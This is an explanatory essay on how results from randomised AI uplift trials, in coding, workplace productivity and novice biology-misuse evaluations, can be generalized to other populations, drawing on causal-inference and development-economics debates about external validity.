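# Generalizing from AI uplift trials to real-world productivity and risk

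## What is an uplift trial, and what are its results used to decide?

An uplift trial is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares how well they do. The uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to the AI, compared with a stated alternative. Researchers have run such trials on programmers, law students, customer-service staff and laboratory novices. Economists and firms use the results to forecast productivity, while AI developers and governments use them to judge whether a model makes dangerous acts easier. Both uses apply the results to people who were not in the trial. Development economists, who adopted the same method earlier, have argued for two decades about when that is justified.

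The best-known coding trial is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. Forty-five got GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, and 50 did not. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a cut of 55.8%. Most of the programmers lived in India or Pakistan. The paper nevertheless suggests that the result would have a notable effect on growth if extrapolated to the 4.6 million people in American computing and mathematical occupations, whose pay came to about 2% of GDP. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), a report co-written by GitHub, cites the same trial near the start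 of its forecast that AI coding tools could add over $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030. The forecast itself relies on a different number, the roughly 30% of Copilot's suggestions that users accept.

Forecasters have also used the results of a laboratory trial to reassess risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. Of those with AI and the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues then told 65 forecasters the result and asked again for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it; the median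 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested mostly Boston-area undergraduates with mid-2025 models, whereas the forecast concerned anyone who might cause an outbreak in 2028, with whatever models they had by then.

Each reading adds assumptions that the experiment did not test. Generalizing in these ways can still be reasonable, since hardly anyone would pay for a trial to learn only about its participants.

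### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe a trial by supposing that every participant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because each person either gets the AI or doesn't. The table below gives both outcomes for eight invented people attempting one task, along with the part researchers would see.

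| Person | With AI | Without AI | Effect | Assigned to | Researchers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | fails | +1 | AI | success |
| B | succeeds | fails | +1 | control | failure |
| C | succeeds | fails | +1 | control | failure |
| D | succeeds | succeeds | 0 | AI | success |
| E | fails | succeeds | −1 | control | success |
| F | fails | fails | 0 | AI | failure |
| G | fails | fails | 0 | AI | failure |
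| H | fails | fails | 0 | control | failure |

Four of the eight would succeed if all had the AI, and two would if none had it. The average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across the group, is therefore 2/8, or 25 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, or 50%/25% = 2. In this draw, the researchers see two successes out of four with AI and one out of four without, so their estimates of both figures are exactly right.

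They were lucky, because if chance had put A, B, C and D in the AI group, they would have seen 100% against 25% and reported an effect three times too large. There are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, and the estimates from all 70 average exactly 25 points. Random assignment guarantees that the errors average to zero over all possible splits, and they shrink as the groups grow. If people choose for themselves instead, and A to D take up the AI because they have a fair idea that they will do well with it, the misleading split that random assignment produces once in 70 draws happens every time.

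The average does not show that the AI harmed E. It also depends on the mix of people in the trial, so the average effect in another population could differ even if the trial had no flaws. In a population with ten people like F for every one like A, the same AI would have an average effect of 9 points.

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when a trial's result is applied to another population. If AI raises the success rate in a trial from 25% to 50%, the risk ratio is 2 and the difference is 25 points. In a population where only 2% succeed without AI, the ratio predicts 4% with it and the difference predicts 27%. We can't tell from the trial which of the two stays constant, if either does. Ratios are also imprecise when success is rare. In the laboratory trial the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as compatible with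 a large reduction as with a doubling. The apparent size of the coding result also depends on the scale. Taking 55.8% less time per task equals completing 2.26 times as many tasks per hour, although Peng and colleagues call it a 55.8% increase in productivity.

### Compared with what?

A trial also has to define Y(0) by specifying the control condition, which is what the comparison group may use. This choice determines what "uplift" means in that trial. If 10% of novices complete a task with a textbook, 25% with internet search, 40% with last year's AI model and 45% with this year's, then the new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over the textbook, 20 over internet search and 5 over last year's model.

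Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A ministry that wants to know how far AI has changed what novices can do needs the comparison with search. A company deciding whether to release a model whose predecessor is already widely available has more use for the 5-point difference between the two models, but that comparison has limits. An expert in the interview study described below warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each model is compared with the last one, so each step looks small while the total grows.

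Most published trials of dangerous capabilities use the internet alone as the baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) defines uplift as doing better than with internet-only resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by Amazon and outside specialists, also uses public tools alone as its baseline. It measures help with starting work from scratch separately from help with improving existing work, since a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

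What counts as "the internet" varies between trials. Peng and colleagues let their control group use search and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Hong and colleagues blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries on search pages, and let participants read forums but not post. As AI features spread through ordinary software, researchers have to build an internet without them, and fewer and fewer people would actually use an internet like that if they didn't have the AI being tested.

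Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to harm by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change between model versions, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies an improvement, but AI may not improve performance, as in METR's 2025 trial with software developers.

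### What can go wrong, and where

Internal validity is whether a trial correctly measures the effect for those who took part. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but later events can make them less so. Peng and colleagues compared times only among finishers, 35 in each group, or 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without. Finishing was not random, so the headline figure is not quite a randomised comparison. The gap in completion rates is small and may be noise, so this probably explains little of the 90-minute difference. Participants also know whether they have the AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People without it may lose heart, which inflates the measured effect, or try harder to prove a point, which shrinks it.

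Construct validity is whether a trial's tasks and measures represent what the decision is about. The task instructions described the web server as a "toy". Participants were paid between $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, and twelve automatic tests were the only check on the quality of their code. The trial is a fair measure of speed on a small, well-specified job. But it gives what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" to someone who wants to know about software development, which involves colleagues, old code and long projects.

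External validity is whether the effect also holds for other people, settings or times. It is separate from the other two kinds of validity, so even if a trial in Boston measures the right thing without error, its result may still not hold in Nairobi.

The table of potential outcomes also relies on the unstated assumption that each person has only two outcomes, whatever happens to the other seven. A spillover violates this assumption. If A, who has the AI, passes a good template to B, who does not, then B's result depends on A's assignment and no longer shows what happens without AI. Contamination is a more direct problem, in which members of the control group break the rules and use AI themselves. When the AI helps, both problems usually make the measured effect too small.

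Hong and colleagues measured contamination, meaning AI use by the internet-only group, and found that 4 of its 76 members admitted to occasional use, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had gained the full benefit of AI throughout, the measured effect would have shrunk by only about 5%, and excluding them changed no conclusion. The weakness of this figure is that it relies on participants admitting they broke the rules. Contamination is likely to be higher in longer trials outside a laboratory, where devices aren't blocked and participants aren't supervised. Making a trial more realistic therefore helps external validity but tends to reduce internal validity.

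### The field as its practitioners describe it

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, for their 2026 paper *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial). The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised with at least two groups. Six were mainly about biology, and the rest covered software, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Seven were designed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. Nine were public, four were under review, and the other three will probably stay private for security or commercial reasons.

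Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. If 110 people are split evenly into two groups and about a quarter of each group succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 16 percentage points either way. That is too wide to detect a modest effect, let alone a difference in the effect between beginners and experts. Most teams used convenience samples, recruiting whoever was reachable and willing through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

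The interview study has the same limitation. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, largely on one another's recommendation, and 16 accepted. Of those, 14 worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, despite repeated invitations. The study therefore covers a network of mostly American, mostly non-industry researchers in the summer of 2025. It includes almost nothing about the trials that companies run before releasing a model, which may matter most for decisions.

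Interviewees repeatedly noted that a trial assumes a fixed treatment and a clear comparison, while AI models, their users' skill and the available alternatives all keep changing. A trial estimates the effect of one model, on one set of people, at one task, at one time, but people often use the result to inform broader and longer-term decisions. One expert pointed out that people conflate two questions: how well users do with AI now, and how well they would do if a company released the model and they had a few years to get better at using it. Trials measure the first, although safety decisions usually depend on the second. Another worry was that researchers must pick one pathway to study misuse at all, and finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on the others.

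Paskov and colleagues did not count how often decision-makers misread trials in this way, but Gupta and colleagues report that their findings informed choices about safeguards and deployment. Several developers also tie releases to risk thresholds that such evidence helps them check. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, defends the practice within limits. The trial surprised most experts and showed how novices fare without AI, which had been disputed. But it tested only one threat model (an account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources), and it may understate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

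### The chain of inference

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for a claim that stays within its evidence. For the coding trial, the claim would be roughly that, among 95 freelancers writing a small web server in a single task in mid-2022, assignment to Copilot cut completion time among finishers by 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%) compared with search and Stack Overflow. Forecasting GDP from that result requires four further steps of inference.

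One step in using a trial's results is generalizing from its sample to the target population, which is the people, tasks and settings that the decision concerns. There is already some evidence on this step for coding. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that every later extension to a broader population found a lower figure than the original, and that the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found roughly half. The gap between sample and target population is wider for misuse, because no one can recruit the attackers.

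Pilot results are also used to estimate the effects of wide use. Many people who could use a tool don't, or use it for only part of their work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) makes a simple correction for this by taking speed-ups of 21% to 55% from experiments and assuming that programmers use AI 30% of the time, which gives an overall speed-up of 6.3% to 16.5%. When every programmer has the tool, code may also become cheaper, and a firm may lose its advantage over its rivals.

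Going from time saved on individual tasks to total output also requires assumptions. An hour saved on writing code adds to output only if the hour goes to something useful and no later stage, such as review, holds the work up. *Who is using AI to code?* also estimates that AI's effect on programming is worth $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year in the United States. The estimate explicitly assumes that extra code does not lower the value of code, that Python is typical of other languages, and that open-source projects use AI about as much as companies do. A trial that randomises individuals on a single task cannot test any of these assumptions.

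The last link is from today's model to the next. Errors in the other links tend to exaggerate the effect, but this one can lead researchers to underestimate it, because a stronger model may have a large effect where the trial found none. Researchers also have the least time to deal with this link. METR counted four new frontier models launched during the eight-week laboratory trial.

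## What must be true for a result to hold somewhere else?

Random assignment decides which participants in a trial get the AI, but it does not make those participants representative of the target population. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for physicians, notes that estimating an effect in a population would require random sampling, which is virtually impossible when patients join a trial as they arrive at the clinic. Most AI trials use convenience samples, so their results apply to the target population only under further assumptions, which economists and statisticians have specified exactly.

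### The reweighting formula

In a hypothetical trial, 80% of the participants are experts on the software they work on and 20% are newcomers. Access to AI cuts the experts' weekly output by 10%, because correcting its suggestions takes them longer than writing the code themselves, and raises the newcomers' output by 30%. If both groups produce the same amount without AI, the average effect is 0.8 × (−10%) + 0.2 × 30% = −2%. A company with 30% experts and 70% newcomers decides not to buy the tool because of this result, but the average effect there would be 0.3 × (−10%) + 0.7 × 30% = +18%. The average effect is positive when newcomers make up more than a quarter of the staff.

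The general formula is:

target effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

The effects come from the trial and the shares come from a staff list or survey, so nobody in the target population needs to have tried the AI.

*Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) proved that this formula gives the right answer if the original trial assigned treatment at random and two conditions hold: no unmeasured moderator differs between the sample and the target, and every group in the target appears in the sample. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), a study of energy-saving trials, calls these two conditions external unconfoundedness and external overlap. Epidemiologists call them exchangeability and positivity, as do many of the studies reviewed in *When, why and how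 are estimated effects transported between populations*.

Researchers can check overlap by counting how many people in the target population belong to groups that the trial never enrolled. Suppose 10% do, and the outcome is success or failure. The AI could change their success rate by anything from −100 to +100 percentage points, so the average effect in the target population is uncertain by 10 points either way, however large the trial. Hotz and colleagues suggest narrowing the claim to the groups found in both the trial and the target population.

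Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the invented trial had 100 participants, only 20 would be newcomers, but they would carry 70% of the weight in the prediction. If output varied equally in both groups, the confidence interval around +18% would be 60% wider than the one around −2%, and the trial would need about 2.6 times as many participants to make it as narrow.

### When a moderator goes unmeasured

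External unconfoundedness is the harder condition to check, because it concerns characteristics that nobody measured. According to a World Bank blog post on Allcott's paper, an unmeasured characteristic is a problem only if it both changes the effect and differs between the sample and the target. A result can therefore still hold when people in the target are much better at the task than people in the trial, as long as both groups gain the same amount from the AI.

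Suppose that the newcomers' 30% gain is an average over two groups. Newcomers who already use AI regularly gain 45%, while the rest lose 15% because they trust bad suggestions. Three-quarters of the newcomers in the trial were regular users, which gives the 30%. In the company only a quarter are, so its newcomers gain 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × (−15%) = 0%. The true effect in the company is then 0.3 × (−10%) + 0.7 × 0% = −3%, not the +18% from the formula. By using the formula, the company makes the wrong decision when it would otherwise have made the right one. It could not have found the problem in the trial's results, since randomisation worked and both subgroup averages were accurate.

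One question about AI use, asked before the trial began, would have fixed this by separating newcomers with AI experience from those without it. But only five of the trial's 100 participants would have been newcomers without AI experience, and those five would have represented more than half of the company's staff.

Allcott describes a similar case in surgery. Two large trials in the 1990s tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on the artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. They found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients. Reweighting by the patients' age or illness would not have revealed this, because the operation's effect depended on the hospital.

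Hotz and colleagues call features that everyone in a place shares "macro-effects". These features are a particular problem for single-site trials. If all the participants work under the same rules for reviewing code, the trial can't show how the effect changes under other rules, however many people take part. Such features can matter more than personal ones. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) used census data from around the world to compare 166 replications of one natural experiment on family size and work. It found that place-level variables reduced errors in predicting the effect elsewhere more than individual ones did.

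Comparing control groups across sites partly tests whether a result will hold elsewhere. Hotz and colleagues did this with four American job-training trials from the 1980s. The control groups received no services at any site, so their later earnings should have matched once the researchers adjusted for background. Among people who had worked in the previous year, adjustment removed many of the differences between sites, and it did about as well among the trainees. It did worse for people with no recent work, which suggests that they differed in some unmeasured way. Researchers could make the same comparison between two AI trials with identical control conditions. A mismatch would be a clear warning against generalizing from one to the other, though a match would be weaker evidence, because people who do equally well without AI may still gain different amounts from it.

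The formula also assumes that the treatment and the outcome are the same in both places. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that causal claims need construct validity as well as a sound design. "Access to Copilot" refers to a different tool now than it did in 2022, and reweighting the trial's participants can't correct for that.

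### Drawing the differences

Any two populations differ in countless ways, but most of the differences don't affect whether a result transfers. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method for finding the ones that do. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that the literature consists mainly of "threats", or lists of what might go wrong. Listing threats looks prudent, they say, while stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to state the assumptions that, if true, would allow a result to transfer.

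A selection diagram starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The researcher then adds a marker pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. By leaving a variable unmarked, the researcher assumes that it arises in the same way in both. The researcher then uses a set of rules called the do-calculus to work out whether the trial's result can be converted into an effect for the target population, and which measurements that would require. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends this test to any selection diagram.

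*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) presents three diagrams, each of which requires a different treatment of the data. In the simplest, the populations differ in age, and the solution is to reweight by age, as the company reweighted by expertise.

In another case, the populations have the same ages but differ in how some other measure depends on age. For example, two firms might have equally experienced programmers, but one calls people "senior" after two years and the other after eight. An analyst who saw that one firm had more seniors might reweight the trial's results by job title. This would introduce an error, because the title doesn't change the AI's effect on anyone and the trial's average already applies. Adjusting for every visible difference can therefore make an estimate less accurate.

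In the remaining diagram, the populations differ in how a variable responds to the treatment. Suppose that access to AI changes how carefully people check their code, which changes the number of faults, and that people at the target firm check less carefully than the trial's participants did. To correct for this, the analyst has to observe how carefully AI users at the target firm check their code, since a survey of the staff's backgrounds would not show it, and combine that with the trial's data on checking and faults. Even then, the answer is right only if no hidden trait, such as diligence, affects both checking and faults, or both AI use and checking.

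Some diagrams allow no conversion. If faults arise by a different process in the target, and hidden traits influence both who uses AI there and how well they do, the only solution is to run a trial there. Knowing this before paying for a survey is useful. However, the method can't establish whether the diagram is correct, and leaving out a marker is as much an assumption as anything in the reweighting formula.

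### What randomisation earns

Scholars have long disputed how useful a trial is without that background knowledge. The best-known round of the dispute began in 2018 with *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. They say they oppose "magical thinking" about trials, not trials themselves. In their view, a trial shows that the treatment worked for the people in it. Expecting the same result elsewhere requires knowing the treatment's support factors, the other conditions a cause needs in order to have its effect. For example, a television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. Similarly, paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve the children's health where there is no working clinic.

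The average effect therefore reflects the treatment and its support factors together. Deaton and Cartwright accept that reweighting can help when the mix of known factors changes, but they worry more that the factors themselves may be different or absent in a new place. They also find it ironic that randomisation is attractive because it works without knowledge of the other causes of the outcome, yet researchers need that knowledge to use the result elsewhere.

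Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, was more optimistic. He sees experiments as part of a "credibility revolution" that began in the late 1980s, when economists started to pay closer attention to what justified their causal claims, and he feared that the critique would weaken that habit. In an earlier exchange with Deaton, Imbens (2009) argued more fully in *Better LATE Than Nothing* that a credible estimate for part of a population is better than a doubtful estimate for all of it.

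Imbens gives the example of a Californian official deciding whether to cut class sizes. The official has an experiment from Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools and a study of natural variation in class size in Connecticut. Imbens considers Connecticut the most similar to California, and the Tennessee experiment the most credible on cause and effect. None of the three studies is conclusive for California, but he thinks a positive finding in any of them should raise the official's estimate of the effect there.

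Other defenders went further, and Deaton and Cartwright (2018) answer them one by one in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*. Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele had written that other methods share all the problems of trials and add some of their own. This argument is strong when both kinds of study cover the same people, but weaker when the choice is between a trial on different people and observational data on the people of interest. Allcott found that energy-saving trials at other sites were a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the site in question, but this evidence comes from a single programme.

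Stephen Raudenbush suggested describing the sample in enough detail for informed readers to judge whether the result would extend to similar groups. Deaton and Cartwright ask in what ways the groups must be similar. A description helps only if it includes the features that change the effect, and choosing those features requires causal knowledge. John Ioannidis claimed that medical trials do not disagree across settings if one compares relative effects. Deaton and Cartwright doubt this for medicine and are certain that it is false for economics. Their doubt about medicine has some support. *When randomization is not enough* discusses conflicting trials of β-blockers, a class of heart drug, and argues that the drugs' benefits depend on the surrounding conditions.

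Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's criticism of randomized trials but was puzzled that they had ignored his theory of how to combine data from different sources. They replied that they were happy to recommend the theory, with two caveats. It leaves out cases where causes run both ways at once, as with supply, demand and price. It also shows which facts would have to be true, while they are concerned with the evidence for those facts.

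The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Imbens accepts that external validity is a much more severe problem in economics than in medicine, because a vaccine works through stable biology while a school reform depends on the schools. He also agrees with Deaton that repeating the same experiment teaches little, and that theory should guide the choice of new settings. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), rejects some of Deaton and Cartwright's criticisms of randomisation as invalid but much prefers their section on generalising. Deaton later wrote in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, published by The India Forum, that proponents and critics had learned from one another, at least to some extent.

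Imbens would let a good trial from elsewhere shift his estimate unless he had a reason to discount it, but Deaton and Cartwright want positive reasons before they count the result as evidence about a new place. Imbens's rule seems sensible for a firm choosing a coding tool that it can cancel next month. It is harder to defend when a government would use a null result from one group of novices as reassurance about everyone else.

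### Moderators in AI trials

At least five moderators are plausible in almost any AI trial. Researchers should record them before assigning participants to groups, because access to the AI can change some of them.

Skill with AI affects how much of the model's ability a user can apply to a task. A skilled user asks better questions and, perhaps more importantly, notices bad answers. This skill is spreading, so a trial's participants may be less skilled than people in the same occupation a year later. Self-reports measure this skill poorly, and a short practical test would be better.

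Familiarity with the task can increase or reduce the effect. Experts have less to learn from the AI, as in the invented trial, but complete beginners may not know enough to use good advice. If so, people with some experience would gain the most, and a trial that compared only beginners with experts would miss those gains.

Uplift is the difference between how people perform with an AI and how they perform with the alternative, so it depends on how good the alternative is. A programmer who sits next to the person who wrote the code has less to gain from an AI than one who works alone. Everyone at a site tends to share colleagues, manuals and search tools, so the quality of the alternative is often a macro-effect that a single-site trial can't adjust for.

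Motivation differs between trials and ordinary life. Peng and colleagues paid their programmers up to eight times as much for finishing quickly, while most employees earn the same salary however fast they work. A highly motivated person might benefit more from the AI, or might succeed without it. If the target population includes people far more determined than any volunteer, the trial also fails the overlap condition, and reweighting the results can't make up for their absence.

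The time available matters most when the outcome is success by a deadline. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks, so a participant without AI who would have succeeded in the tenth week counted as a failure. If AI mainly speeds people up, its measured effect on success rates will be large under a tight deadline and small under a generous one. If people need weeks to learn to use the AI well, the effect could instead be larger under the generous deadline.

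Measuring all five moderators is easy, but estimating the effect for every combination of them takes many participants. Splitting each moderator into just high and low gives 32 groups. The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, which averages fewer than two people with AI and fewer than two without in each group. Researchers need far fewer people if they assume that each moderator shifts the effect by a fixed amount, whatever the others are. But this assumption would miss cases where a person needs two things at once, such as enough biology to follow a protocol and enough time to repeat it.

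## How much do effects differ from one setting to another?

Moderators explain why an effect might change between settings, but researchers need many trials of similar treatments in different places to estimate how large the change is likely to be. Development economists have such trials because governments and charities have tested the same kinds of programme, such as cash transfers and school meals, in many countries.

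Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared results for 20 types of programme and found large differences in effects. The data were 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of a guide to trial design. In the version of the work Vivalt presented in June 2019, 474 of the evaluations were randomised. Vivalt found that, for the median pairing of a programme with an outcome, predictions based on the results got the sign of another study's effect right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

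Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, a blog post about an early draft, reports that the median study differed from the average for its type of programme by a little under 50% of that average. If school meals raised test scores by 10 points on average, for example, a typical study would find a gain of about 5 or 15 points. The mean gap was larger, at about 80%. Some of the variation is predictable. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, and accounting for such characteristics reduced the spread appreciably.

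These gaps overstate how much the true effects differ, because small trials would produce different results by chance even if a programme worked equally well everywhere. The next step is to separate that noise from real differences.

### The hierarchical model

Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats each trial's result as the product of two random steps:

true effect at a site = mean effect + that site's deviation from the mean

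estimate at a site = true effect at that site + sampling error

In the model, each site's true effect deviates from the average effect. These deviations average zero, and their standard deviation is the between-site spread. Each trial reports a standard error, so researchers know roughly how much the estimates should scatter by chance. If the estimates scatter more than that, researchers using the model attribute the excess to real differences between sites.

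If the spread of true effects across sites is zero, every trial measures the same effect, and researchers can treat them all as one large trial. If the spread is enormous, each trial is informative only about its own site. For spreads in between, the model moves each site's estimate part of the way towards the mean. Suppose the mean effect is 20, the spread is 25, and a small trial reports 60 with a standard error of 25. Chance and real differences between sites then explain the high result equally well, so the model's estimate for that site is 40.

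Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, applied this model to seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households. The trials took place in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines, with interest rates from 12% to 100% a year. On average, access to loans raised household business profit by about $7 every two weeks, from a baseline of about $95 in the control groups. The 95% interval ran from −$3 to $24.50.

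About 60% of the variation that earlier reviewers had seen between the trials was sampling noise. The true effects were moderately similar, even though the control groups' outcomes differed greatly between countries. The remaining differences were mostly among households that had run a business before. For households without that experience, the effect on profit was close to zero everywhere. Meager therefore considers the trials reasonably informative about comparable places, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Vivalt's. The two conclusions are compatible, since Vivalt looked at 20 kinds of programme and Meager at one. However, seven trials is a small number for estimating how much effects vary.

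### The average and the next site

Readers often confuse two intervals from a hierarchical model. The confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely researchers know the average effect across sites, while the prediction interval shows where the true effect at a new site is likely to be.

Suppose trials of an AI tool in many firms give a mean gain of 20%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the true effect varies between firms with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 20 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 10% to 30%. The effect in a new firm is less certain because it depends on both the error in the mean and the variation between firms. Their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 25²) ≈ 25.5 points, so the 95% prediction interval for the new firm is 20 ± 1.96 × 25.5, or about −30% to 70%.

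The tool clearly helps on average, yet there is about a one in five chance that it would slow the next firm down. More trials would hardly change that chance. With four times as many firms, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 15% to 25%, but the prediction interval would still run from −29% to 69%. Researchers can make the prediction interval much narrower only by learning why firms differ.

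Ignoring the spread in effects also makes the average look more certain than it is. When Meager pooled the microcredit trials as if they had all measured the same effect, the estimated increase in business revenue from loans was statistically significant, with an interval from $4.60 to $40.40. The hierarchical model, which lets the effect vary between trials, gave an interval that includes zero, from −$1.40 to $43.50.

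The prediction interval applies to a new site only if that site is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that before seeing any results, researchers have no reason to expect a higher or lower effect there than at the old sites. A firm whose staff are far more skilled than the workers in the trials does not meet this condition. Meager warns that the microcredit results may not extend to places where nobody could plausibly have run a trial.

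### A weaker study from the right place

A large spread also changes which evidence is worth trusting. An official may have to choose between a trial from abroad and a local study that compares people who joined a programme with similar people who did not. The local study is probably biased, because those who join differ in ways nobody measured. In *Context Matters for Size*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) compare the expected squared error of the two:

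error of the local study = sampling variance + bias²

error of the trial from elsewhere = sampling variance + variance of the true effect across settings

When both samples are equally large, the local study is the better guide if its bias is smaller than the spread of effects between sites. The formula for the trial understates the trial's likely error, because two randomly chosen sites differ from each other by more, on average, than either differs from the mean.

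Pritchett and Sandefur give an example from research on class size. In an Indian experiment, the estimated effect of larger classes on test scores was 0.064, while a simple non-experimental comparison in the same data gave 0.027. A well-known trial in the United States found −0.27. As a prediction of the Indian experiment's result, the Indian non-experimental estimate has a squared error of 0.0014, and the American trial's estimate has a squared error of 0.112, about 80 times as large. Pritchett and Sandefur call such calculations illustrative because so few countries have both kinds of estimate.

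Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, extended the comparison to microcredit, migration and education, and again found that local non-experimental evidence had the smaller error, though its advantage shrank as the number of trials elsewhere grew. Pritchett (2023), in *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice*, describes the microcredit result more cautiously, saying that the local evidence was more accurate "only sometimes". It was always more accurate for business profits, but for household consumption the average of all the trials was slightly better.

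The same paper adds two larger tests. The first looks at how many times more a worker with little schooling would earn in the United States than at home. Across 42 countries the ratio averages 4.9 and ranges from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. Predicting each country's ratio from the overall average gives a typical error of 3.26, compared with 1.70 for the country's own non-experimental estimate. The second test looks at how much private schools improve mathematics scores in 29 countries. The error is 0.24 standard deviations using the overall average and 0.18 using the local estimate. In both tests, subtracting the average bias found across countries from the local estimate gives smaller errors than either method, at 1.48 for the earnings ratio and 0.10 standard deviations for mathematics scores.

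These tests probably favour local evidence. Pritchett took the "true" effects from earlier studies that had statistically corrected the local estimates, not from trials, so any error in a country's data affects both figures and makes them agree more closely. The schools result also depends on Morocco, without which the overall average does slightly better. In Allcott's energy-saving trials the ranking was reversed, and results from other sites were more accurate than local non-experimental estimates. Which kind of evidence does better depends on how large the bias in local estimates is relative to the spread of effects across settings, and both have to be measured for AI.

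### AI in the workplace

AI researchers have far fewer comparable studies than development economists do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents at a software company. The company mostly introduced its AI assistant in stages rather than at random, so the study compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. Cui and colleagues (2026) combined randomised trials of a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Otis and colleagues (2025) gave small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser or a standard business guide.

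*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on data-science problems outside their usual work. One group had a short training session on ChatGPT, and the other had one on resources such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of programmers working on their own projects.

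| Study | Sample | Tool and date | Measure | Average result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | GPT-3-based assistant, 2020–21 | problems resolved per hour | 15% more |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | completed coding tasks | 26% more (standard error 10 points) |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners | GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, 2023 | revenue and profit | no detectable change |
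| Wiles and colleagues | 487 consultants who submitted work | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | score relative to data scientists | 49, 20 and 17 points higher on three tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, February–June 2025 | time per task | 19% longer |

The newest tools in the table date from the first half of 2025, and programmers have since moved to agents that can work on a task unattended. The studies still show how much effects differ between settings, but they aren't useful for estimating a current model's effect in any of them.

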